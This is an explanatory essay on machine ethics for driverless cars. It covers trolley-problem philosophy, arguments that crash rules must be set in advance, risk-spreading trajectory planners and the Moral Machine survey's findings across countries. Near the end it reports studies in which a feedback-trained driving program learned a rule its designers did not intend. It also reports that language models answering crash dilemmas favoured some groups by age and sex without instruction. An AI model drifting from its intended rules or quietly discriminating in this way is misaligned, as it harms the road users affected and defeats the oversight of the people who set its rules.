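# Can societies agree on how machines should make life-or-death choices, and does public trust depend on it?

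## The question and the argument behind it

A driverless car is a car whose software does all the driving, at least on certain roads. Developers of these cars promise fewer crashes than human drivers have, but some crashes will still happen. For a little over a decade, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have argued about what the software should do when a crash is unavoidable and it can only affect who dies. The same question arises for software that rations hospital treatment or fires weapons, but researchers have studied cars the most.

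Suppose the brakes of a driverless car fail as it approaches a crossing. If the car stays on course, it will kill three pedestrians on the crossing. Its only alternative is to swerve into a wall, which will kill its one passenger. A situation like this, where every available action kills or gravely harms someone, is a dilemma case. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about similar cases in a set of online surveys. Three years later, *The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reported on a website where millions of people around the world had judged such cases.

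### Why a machine is not a panicking driver

A human driver about to crash has a second or two to react and no plan. She swerves or freezes, and few people would afterwards call that a decision. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) describes a driver who is startled by a small animal, veers into oncoming traffic and kills a family. He would probably not be prosecuted for that alone, because he acted without forethought, malice or negligence.

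The people who write a car's software can't claim they acted on reflex, because they make their decisions far from the scene and without time pressure, a year or more ahead by Lin's account. Lin gives the example of a driverless car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit the car from behind. The car's software detects the truck and moves the car out of the way, which spares the passenger whiplash but clears the truck's path to the children. A human driver might well have done the same in a panic, and people would forgive her. Lin thinks a court could treat the programmer's decision as premeditated homicide if she foresaw the result, and as gross negligence if she didn't. In an interview on the website of Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, he calls this kind of programming "pre-scripting the accident".

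Every car in a fleet that runs the same version of the driving software will respond in the same way to the same inputs, whereas a human driver's reflex affects only one incident. Writing the software is therefore closer to setting a policy than to making a single choice.

Programmers can set the policy without writing an explicit instruction such as "kill the passenger". Lin expects them to use a cost function, a formula that assigns an expected cost to each thing the car could do next and selects the action with the lowest. Somebody has to decide how much weight the formula gives to a pedestrian's death, a passenger's death or a broken leg. Lin argues that no measurement will reveal these weights, so people have to stipulate them and "ideally agree upon" them. Leaving them out doesn't help much, since a car with no instruction for brake failure will still do something, most likely carry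 on in its lane, and somebody will have sold it in that condition.

A decision rule is an instruction that determines what the machine does in a dilemma case. The two that come up constantly are the casualty-minimising rule, which picks the action with the fewest expected deaths even if the passenger dies, and the passenger-protecting rule, which puts the people inside the car first. In the brake-failure case, a car following the first rule hits the wall and a car following the second hits the pedestrians.

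### The trolley problem

Philosophers were arguing about runaway vehicles long before driverless cars were on sale. The usual starting point is Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot, a British philosopher, compared two people who could each save five lives at the expense of one. The first is the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. The second is a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless the court punishes someone for a certain crime. He can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but they are appalled by the thought of the judge having the innocent man executed. The puzzle is why they judge the two cases differently. Lillehammer,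 in *The Trolley Problem*, stresses that the trolley problem proper is this comparison, and that a single story about a tragic choice on a railway line doesn't pose it.

One old answer is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists used in the abortion debate. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm she foresees but does not intend, even when intending that harm would be wrong. The tram driver does not need anyone to die, so if the man on the track survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver has no reason to kill him. The judge does need a death, and if the hanging failed he would have to kill his victim another way. Foot saw the appeal of this doctrine but proposed a different explanation. She distinguished negative duties not to harm people from positive duties to help them, and held that negative duties generally weigh more. The driver will injure someone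 whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one person in order to help others, so he would break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, retold the driver's story with failed brakes and compared it with that of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. Everyone she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. She then imagined that the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die, but if he throws the switch, he kills one. Foot's ranking of duties would seem to forbid throwing the switch, but Thomson thought the passer-by may do so.

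Thomson next considered Kant's idea that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The surgeon uses his victim, the healthy visitor, in the sense that the plan would fail without him, whereas the passer-by could save the five even if the side track were empty. Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the main line and only the one man's heavy body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. The passer-by now needs him there. She could not believe that the extra track made so large a moral difference.

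Thomson later changed her mind and concluded that the passer-by is not permitted to throw the switch. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a paper about that reversal, argues that her later view is also mistaken, and acknowledges that every proposed solution is controversial.

### Judging by outcomes and judging by duties

Most answers to cases like these come from one of two families. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarianism is the best-known version, and survey researchers often use "utilitarian" for what is here called a casualty-minimising rule. If every death is certain, a consequentialist choosing between three pedestrians and one passenger only has to count the deaths. If deaths are uncertain, the calculation also needs probabilities, and Lin gives an example. A driverless car on a narrow cliff road meets a school bus that is carrying 28 children and is partly in the car's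 lane. With the bus driver and the car's own occupant, 30 people are at risk. If each has a one in three chance of dying in the collision, the expected toll is 10 deaths, whereas driving off the cliff kills exactly one person, so a casualty-minimising car drives off the cliff. If the bus is replaced with a car holding five people and the chance of death is cut to one in ten, six people are at risk and the expected toll is 0.6, so the same rule keeps the driverless car on the road. The two options have equal expected tolls when the chance of death is one in 30 for the bus and one in six for the car.

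Other philosophers, known as deontologists, hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to fewer deaths. Their reasons include Foot's view that the duty not to harm people takes priority over the duty to help them, the related idea that killing is worse than letting die, and Kant's ban on using people merely as a means.

Deontology can permit swerving. In the brake-failure case, the car is already heading towards three people, so whoever is responsible for its behaviour is much like Foot's tram driver, who will harm someone either way and should harm as few people as possible. On that reading, a deontologist could send the car into the wall. In Lin's variation, a human driver is about to run over five pedestrians when the car's safety system takes control and swerves, killing one person on the other side. The manufacturer has then killed someone, whereas without the intervention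 it would arguably have let five people die. Its position resembles that of Thomson's passer-by, and Lin expects manufacturers to care about the difference between killing and letting die because of their legal liability.

The passenger's consent also matters. People will admire someone who chooses to give up his life for strangers, but it is different when a machine sacrifices a passenger who did not know this could happen. Lin calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not".

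### The argument in four premises

All this might have stayed in the seminar room. What brought it into newspapers and ministries is an argument that runs from the philosophers' disagreement to the fate of the technology. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Machines will face choices in which someone dies whatever they do, so somebody must set a decision rule beforehand.
2. People disagree deeply about what the rule should be.
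3. A shared standard, meaning a decision rule or a set of limits on such rules that holds for everyone, needs an agreement that this disagreement rules out.
4. Without a shared standard, the public will not trust the machines.

If all four claims are true, leaving the rule unwritten doesn't avoid the question, nobody can settle it for everyone, and people will refuse the machines because it is unsettled. That refusal would matter a great deal if the machines were safer than what they replace. Bonnefon and colleagues cited an estimate that driverless cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. If that figure is even roughly right, each year of public refusal means deaths that the cars would have prevented.

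Most people who make this argument state only two or three of its steps. The need for a rule in advance has the widest support. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, reason that since no car can be perfectly safe, programmers must prepare cars for collisions they cannot avoid. Bonnefon and colleagues go further and hold that the software must contain decision rules for dilemma cases even if such cases never arise. Awad and colleagues likewise argued in 2018 that, however rare the cases turn out to be, "we need to agree beforehand" on how to resolve them. They emphasized "we" because, in their view, engineers and ethicists could not settle the matter by themselves. The paper cites Barack Obama for the view that consensus would be important.

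Besides how to count deaths, people disagree about whether the rule should consider age. In another of Lin's cases, the car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Many people would spare the girl, who has most of her life ahead. Yet the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body with some 430,000 members when Lin wrote, commits its members not to discriminate by age. Lin doubts that any answer the industry favours will satisfy everyone. Awad and colleagues found that the weight people give to age and other factors varies between countries.

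Awad and colleagues wrote that even if ethicists all agreed on a solution, the ethicists' work would be "useless" if citizens disliked the solution and kept their old cars. People's willingness to buy driverless cars, and to tolerate other people's on the road, would depend on the "palatability" of the rules the cars follow. They also predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, if policymakers decide to give children no special protection. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reconstructs their reasoning as a moral case for asking the public: if the cars may become much safer than ordinary ones, it is important that people accept them, so the cars should crash in ways people find acceptable.

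On this view, dilemma cases matter even though they are rare. Bonnefon and colleagues expected the emotional force of these cases to give them far more weight in people's minds than their frequency would justify. Lin compared the cars to military robots. Activists were already campaigning against these robots before they existed, partly because they believed no machine should have the power to make life-and-death decisions. Lin thought carmakers could face the same reaction if they seemed not to take ethics seriously. il manifesto global, the English edition of an Italian newspaper, put the argument more crudely, telling readers that no one would buy a car that made the wrong decisions. These writers mostly discuss buying and tolerating the cars, which is not quite the same as trusting them.

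The argument has continued since the first wave of headlines. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book published that year by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair on how to regulate dilemma cases. The review quotes their claim that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill".

Premise 3, that disagreement rules out a shared standard, is the one that fewest people state outright. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) treats it as an open question whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". Maxmen's *Nature* news report on the Moral Machine results, *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal*, said only that settling on a universal moral code "could be a thorny task". Awad and colleagues saw a possible obstacle in the split between individualistic and collectivistic cultures, but concluded that the substantial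 disagreements they had measured "may not be fatal" because broad regions of the world showed relative agreement. Anyone who cites their survey as proof that no shared standard is possible therefore needs a further argument, which Awad and colleagues did not make.

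## Whether driverless cars really choose who dies

Many people who build or study driverless cars reject the claim that such machines will face choices in which someone dies whatever they do. David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth in August 2026. He holds that, in theory, a driverless car could not end up in a situation where it can't prevent an accident. Caradisiac reported his view in the French article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, which follows it with a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

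### Why dilemma cases may mislead

Engineers were making a similar point ten years earlier, as Techdirt reported in *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). Techdirt thought the real problem at the time was that driverless cars were so cautious that human drivers kept running into the back of them. The transport researcher Noah Goodall, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich and the psychologist Julian De Freitas have all argued against designing cars around dilemma cases.

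A driverless car can face a choice of who dies only if it is moving fast enough to kill, has noticed the danger too late to stop, and has someone in every path still open to it. It must also be able to steer, and a car that can steer accurately can usually brake, because both depend on the grip of the tyres. On a dry road a car can slow down or accelerate sideways at very roughly 7.5 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h it then needs about 13 metres to stop and about 12 metres to shift three metres to one side, so swerving gains almost nothing. From 100 km/h it needs about 51 metres to stop but only about 25 to make the same shift. The objection that the car could brake instead is therefore good for city streets but weaker for fast roads. Surveys tend to get round it by stipulating that the brakes have failed.

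Real outcomes are also uncertain, whereas survey cases usually offer a choice between certain deaths. Lazar and Klein (2018) point out in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars* that a car may not know whether the figure ahead is a child or a small adult, or whether a fast swerve will work. They imagine a choice between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Someone would put the pensioner at risk only if they thought sparing the child mattered more than five times as much. A survey showing that most people would spare the child doesn't show how much more they value the child's life. Lazar and Klein call this a significant gap because driverless cars make every choice under uncertainty.

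### What the objection leaves standing

Twohig's version is too strong. Waymo itself has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, according to Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025). Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* mentions children who dart into the road from behind an obstruction, often too late for a human driver to see them. Careful programming can't rule that out. But an unavoidable crash isn't necessarily a dilemma. If the child is the only person at risk, the car should brake as hard as it can, and hardly anyone would disagree.

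True dilemmas will be much rarer, but with enough cars on the road some will occur, and the software will do something in each of them. Ethics Alarms' *Self Driving Car Ethics* (2017), a blog post and therefore a second-hand source, quotes Daimler as saying it concentrates on avoiding dilemmas completely. It also quotes Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google X, who said in 2014 that a Google car with no escape "would go for the smaller thing". That is a decision rule, and a bad one if the smaller thing is a child and the larger one is a parked van. According to lecture notes from the University of Colorado, an instruction never to harm a human being doesn't help either, since the car arguably can't obey it.

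The other reply is that a single crash can attract wide publicity. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo robotaxi collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London, and someone posted a photograph online. Many people took the picture as conclusive proof that driverless cars are dangerous, as O'Malley (2026) recounts in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style…*. That was an ordinary collision during a turn across traffic. A crash in which the software seemed to have chosen its victim would presumably cause far more anger.

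Critics of dilemma cases use the same psychology to argue against focusing on them. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warns that people overestimate vivid risks and neglect the everyday harm from conventional traffic, so linking driverless cars with trolley collisions could delay cars that are safer than human drivers. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) adds that press coverage of the thought experiments may be feeding distrust.

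### Everyday driving and the ethics of risk

A more damaging criticism is that the rare cases distract from choices the cars make routinely. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that accident scenarios have dominated a debate that should also cover, for example, how the cars deal with human drivers. One of Himmelreich's examples of a routine choice is how a car approaches a crosswalk with limited visibility. Slowing down protects any pedestrian who may be there but holds up traffic.

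Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented an everyday case to 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry. A driverless car is stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting to get to. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. The framework developed from the interviews allows a car to break a traffic law when following it strictly would undermine more important values.

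Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a proposal to essentially solve the trolley problem by applying the social contract that already governs driving. This is difficult where human drivers depart from the law. They cross the double line to pass a cyclist, for example, although the law tells them not to. Somebody still has to decide whether a driverless car should follow the law or do what human drivers do.

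A driverless car's routine choices, such as how much room to give a cyclist, rarely kill anyone, but a fleet repeats them millions of times. If passing cyclists a little closer raises the chance of a fatal collision by one in a million, about ten more cyclists will die over ten million passes, even though the software never had to pick a victim. Philosophers and engineers who work on the ethics of risk therefore treat every manoeuvre as a way of distributing risk among road users, and ask which distributions are fair. On this view, a dilemma is an extreme case in which every remaining option carries a very high risk.

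### A method for spreading risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) is the best-known attempt to turn this into software. Several times a second, a driverless car has to plan a trajectory, which is its path and speed over the next few seconds. The paper's method does this in four steps.

The software first generates many candidate trajectories and calculates, for each one, the risk to every road user nearby. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm is a number between 0 and 1, which Geisslinger and colleagues estimated from American crash records. It depends heavily on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. Suppose road user A collides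 with road user B. Their masses are $m_A$ and $m_B$, and $u$ is their speed relative to each other, which depends on how fast each is moving and in what direction. The change for A is then

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,u$$

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The model excludes age, gender and quality of life by design, so it satisfies the principle of impartiality, which says that the personal characteristics of possible victims should not affect the decision.

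In the second step, the software sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It can use a trajectory that exceeds this limit only if nothing better exists, so a car that could safely stay behind a group of cyclists is not allowed to squeeze past them.

The third step gives each remaining trajectory a cost. Normally the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no valid trajectory is left, only risk counts. The risk cost is a weighted sum:

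$$J_{Risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$, the Bayes term, is the average risk across all road users. Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the method.
- $J_E$, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- $J_M$, the maximin term, is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm is. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.
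- $J_R$, the responsibility term, discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger, such as a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules by running into the road. The discount never reaches 100%, so the car never ignores anyone altogether.

Finally, the software picks the lowest-cost trajectory from the highest validity level available. The car follows it for one time step, and then the process repeats.

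In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues tested the method, with equal weights, against a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. The car's risk was similar under both, but other people's risk, especially that of pedestrians and cyclists, was clearly lower under the ethical method. But in the crashes that occurred in the simulations, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under either planner. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term.

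### The disagreement comes back as a number

Suppose a car has only two paths left. Path A gives one cyclist a 6% risk of death, and path B gives each of the car's two passengers a 4% risk. Over 100 such encounters, path A would kill about six cyclists and path B about eight passengers.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.06 | 0.08 | A |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.06 | 0.04 | B |
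| Average risk ($J_B$) | 0.020 | 0.027 | A |
| Average difference in risk ($J_E$) | 0.040 | 0.027 | B |
| Worst possible harm ($J_M$) | death | death | tie |

A rule that minimises casualties picks A, and a rule that keeps the highest individual risk as low as possible picks B. Geisslinger and colleagues' maximin term doesn't settle the choice, because it ignores probability and someone could die on either path. If each of the three people counts as a separate road user and nobody is to blame, their formula picks A when the Bayes weight is more than twice the equality weight, and B when it is less. The simulations used equal weights, which would lead to B and put the risk on the passengers.

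People who disagreed about whom to save can disagree just as strongly about that ratio. The passengers chose to make the trip and the cyclist had no say in it, which is a reason to prefer B. A buyer who wants a rule that protects passengers will insist on A. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They write that these values should come from "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users", but that consensus does not yet exist.

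*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier critic of the design, who said that Geisslinger and colleagues took some of their principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The average and the equality term oppose each other in the example above, though any method that weighs several considerations will sometimes produce such conflicts.

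Tolksdorf and colleagues' own criticism is that the method measures risk only from the car's position. A driverless car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have precise estimates of both vehicles' paths, while the other driver has none. They also say the method ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each party. That seems wrong, since the formula for speed change gives very different values for the pedestrian and the car.

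The researchers tested their alternative in 683 simulated scenarios. A planner that gave equal weight to the car's perspective and everyone else's raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that considered only the car's perspective. A purely altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. These figures depend on the researchers' hand-set guesses about how well other people can predict the car. Still, passengers may find it easier to accept a few percent more of a small risk than a rule to kill the passenger.

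Some of the researchers who interviewed the 18 specialists found that, in a version of the cyclist case, the highest-scoring manoeuvre depended on the weights used (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*). They scored four possible manoeuvres from the standpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car close behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

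One way to get weights is to ask people. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between two actions by the car and a status quo option in each of 24 scenarios. The outcomes differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, legality, each person's responsibility for the danger, and "fair innings", meaning whether a person has had the chance to live a full life. A statistical model estimated one set of weights for the whole group, and those weights predicted 63.8% of choices.

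Guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so the students' choices had a pattern. But the weights failed to predict more than a third of the choices, even though all the participants were students in the same country. No question set a death against a minor injury, because Gros and colleagues expected physical harm to outweigh everything else. Their list also takes age into account through "fair innings", whereas Geisslinger and colleagues had excluded age on principle. Someone therefore has to decide which factors the public may consider before asking people to weight them.

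### When nobody writes the rule

People can read and argue about the weights in a cost function. Developers can instead train a neural network on recorded driving, or let it practise in simulation and reward good results. The network then turns sensor data into steering and braking, and no line of its code refers to cyclists or passengers in a dilemma. Training still determines in advance what the car will do in such a case, but nobody has chosen that behaviour, and the developers may discover it only by testing.

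Roff (2018), in *The Folly of Trolleys*, argues that anyone who understands the mathematics of this learning will find other design choices far more important morally than trolley cases. One of her main topics is the value function, which estimates how much reward the car can expect from a given situation. Engineers can build ethics into the rewards or penalties used in training. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) does this with the Bayes, equality and maximin terms. The weights on these terms shape what the software learns but no longer directly determine each manoeuvre.

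Training can also produce a different rule from the one its designers intended. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use human feedback to teach a driving program to minimise casualties. Two raters compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one, and the program learned to produce the outcomes they preferred. It matched the casualty-minimising rule in only 42.5% of test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios it sacrificed the car instead, which the raters had favoured. Two raters are too few to show what people in general prefer, but the result shows how a couple of people's preferences can become a car's decision rule without anyone writing them down.

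Some developers are experimenting with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as part of the driving system. In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) tested how five such models handle dilemmas in which the brakes fail and the car must either swerve into a concrete barrier, endangering its passengers, or carry on into a group of pedestrians. The researchers varied each group's size (two, four or six people), ages, sex and risk of dying, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The combinations produced 13,122 scenarios.

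Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini chose to save the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always did. The first two sent the car into the barrier even when that meant a 60% risk of death for six passengers rather than a 40% risk for two pedestrians, so they chose 3.6 expected deaths over 0.8. Xu and colleagues interpret the models' choices as a tendency to minimise overall harm, but that can't be right for the two that never varied.

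Only GPT-4's choices varied enough for a detailed analysis. They also strongly favoured pedestrians, but varied with who was involved. The estimated odds of saving the passengers were about nine times as high when all of them were aged 5 to 29 as when none were (a coefficient of 2.19), and about three times as high when all were female as when all were male (1.16). Young or female pedestrians lowered these odds, but by less. Whether the pedestrians were crossing legally also affected the odds, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

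GPT-4 departed from impartiality by favouring the young and women, though no one had written a rule telling it to. The prompt had, however, told the models to consider several factors at once, which may have encouraged them to use whatever details they were given. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The tests also consisted of written questions in English, and answering those is very different from controlling a car. Differences between suppliers may well persist in newer models. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Meta's Llama 2 favoured passengers over pedestrians. A carmaker that chooses one company's model over another's could be adopting a different decision rule without knowing it.

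## How far moral views differ between people and countries

The claim that people disagree deeply about decision rules rests largely on one data set, which the Moral Machine website gathered between June 2016 and December 2017. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions there about who should die in a crash. *Nature* ran Maxmen's news report under a headline declaring that moral choices are not universal. The data also show a good deal of agreement, and how much disagreement a reader finds depends on how they define it.

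Two people disagree in direction if one would spare a child over a pensioner and the other would spare the pensioner. No single rule can satisfy them both. Two people disagree in strength if both would spare the child over one pensioner, but only one of them would still spare the child if two pensioners would die instead. They will agree about many crashes but disagree about some.

### How the Moral Machine worked

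A visitor saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed, under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one scenario, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. This is a forced choice, a survey design that makes people choose between two outcomes and offers no third answer.

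Each session had 13 scenarios. One was random, and Awad and colleagues designed the other 12 to test six factors, with two scenarios for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. In every scenario the software also randomly varied three other factors: which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. That allows about 26 million scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

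The random variation lets researchers separate the factors. The older group crosses illegally in some scenarios and the younger group does in others, so these differences cancel out over millions of answers. Any remaining gap between younger and older characters is due to age.

### What the numbers mean

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect. This is the probability that visitors spare a group with a certain attribute, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age it came to

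$$P(\text{spare the younger group}) - P(\text{spare the older group}) = 0.49$$

Visitors chose to spare the younger group about three times out of four. One group always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They differ by 0.49, so the probability of sparing the younger group is (1 + 0.49) / 2, or 0.745. "Younger" is relative, because some scenarios asked visitors to choose between children and adults, and others between adults and the elderly.

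The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and younger characters over older ones. The next strongest were for pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally, higher-status people over lower-status people (such as executives over homeless people), fit people over large people, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference, for staying on course over swerving, had an effect of 0.06, which means a split of 53% to 47%.

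This order depends partly on how the researchers built the test. The age scenarios always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues note in their supplement that if they had given equal weight to scenarios with two similar groups, the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large, since age, for example, can't matter when both groups are the same age. The effect of number would have stayed the same, so saving more people and saving younger people would no longer have been nearly tied.

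The average also hides how opinion is divided. At least three very different populations would produce an effect of 0.49 for age:

- Three quarters of people always spare the younger group, and one quarter always spare the older.
- Everyone spares the younger group about three times in four, depending on the other details.
- 49% of people always spare the younger group. The other 51% ignore age and decide on other grounds, so they end up sparing the younger group half the time.

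In the third population, a small majority accepts impartiality about age, but the published figure would still look like a strong public preference for the young. Each session contained only two scenarios designed to test age, too few to tell which kind of person was answering.

### Differences between people

Almost half a million visitors filled in an optional survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues used it to compare opposite groups, such as men and women, or the most conservative and most progressive quarters of respondents. None of the six characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences, and the differences that did appear were small. Men and women both favoured female characters, but women did so more strongly. The oldest and youngest quarters of respondents both favoured younger characters, though most visitors were in their twenties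 or thirties, so the oldest quarter may have included few pensioners.

People still disagreed, and about a quarter of the choices in the age scenarios spared the older group. But how religious, rich or left-wing someone is only weakly predicts whom they would want a driverless car to spare.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The scales of the plots in their supplement give a rough range for each effect. The last column of this table converts each range into the share of choices that went to the favoured side.

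| Preference | Effect, lowest to highest country (approximate) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
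| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

No country came close to reversing any of the first five preferences. Any reversals were probably slight and limited to the last three. Awad and colleagues write that participants favoured women "in nearly all countries", which implies a few exceptions.

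For age, the countries differ by around ten percentage points. Within each country, between a fifth and a third of the choices went against the majority. Disagreement within a country is therefore larger than the difference between countries' averages.

The choice between pedestrians and passengers deserves more attention than its low place in the table suggests, because a carmaker can leave age and status out of its software but must decide how much weight to give its own passengers. Visitors in nearly every country were close to evenly split on this choice, so the countries resemble one another in how divided, or indifferent, their visitors are.

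### Three clusters

To look for patterns, Awad and colleagues rescaled the effects so that each one showed how far a country stood above or below the international average. A clustering program then started with 130 separate countries and kept merging the most similar ones. The result was a tree with three main branches:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains, among others, Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
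- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, along with France and several places with a history of French rule.

The preferences for sparing younger characters and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a much weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Western countries had the strongest preference for staying on course. The clusters hardly differed on pedestrians versus passengers, or on legal versus illegal crossing.

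These differences are in how strongly people hold each preference. On the rescaled measure, a country whose people favour the young, but only mildly, gets a negative score. *Welcome to the Moral Machine Results Visualizer*, a website for exploring the results, also plots countries against the world average and says they differ in "the importance they gave to nine factors".

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses a version of the data in which the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means only that it had the weakest preference of the 117 countries in the ranking. Judging by the range in the table above, Japanese visitors still spared the larger group at least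 two times in three. All 117 countries favoured the many, the young and people of higher status.

Ng and Kasneci studied whether language models that control robots adapt to local views about whom to help first, so their paper reuses the answers from 2016 and 2017 and doesn't test whether opinion has changed since. Based on earlier research on culture, they expect the relative positions of countries to shift only over generations.

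The clusters also match cultural regions less closely than their names suggest. Awad and colleagues divided the tree into nine groups and compared them with the nine cultural regions on a well-known map of world values. The best one-to-one match between groups and regions covered about 54% of the countries. That is far better than chance, but Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with Britain and the United States, and Brazil with Poland and Russia.

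### What goes with the national differences

Awad and colleagues used rank correlations to check whether countries' preferences were related to other facts about the countries. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists put countries in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| Fact about the country | Moral Machine result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More individualistic culture | Stronger preference for the larger group | 0.50 |
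| Greater cultural distance from the US | Overall preferences further from those of the US | 0.49 |
| More individualistic culture | Stronger preference for the young | 0.43 |
| More economic inequality | Stronger preference for higher status | 0.41 |
| Higher income per person | Stronger preference for legal crossing | 0.34 |
| Stronger rule of law | Stronger preference for legal crossing | 0.30 |
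| Better health and survival of women relative to men | Stronger preference for women | 0.29 |

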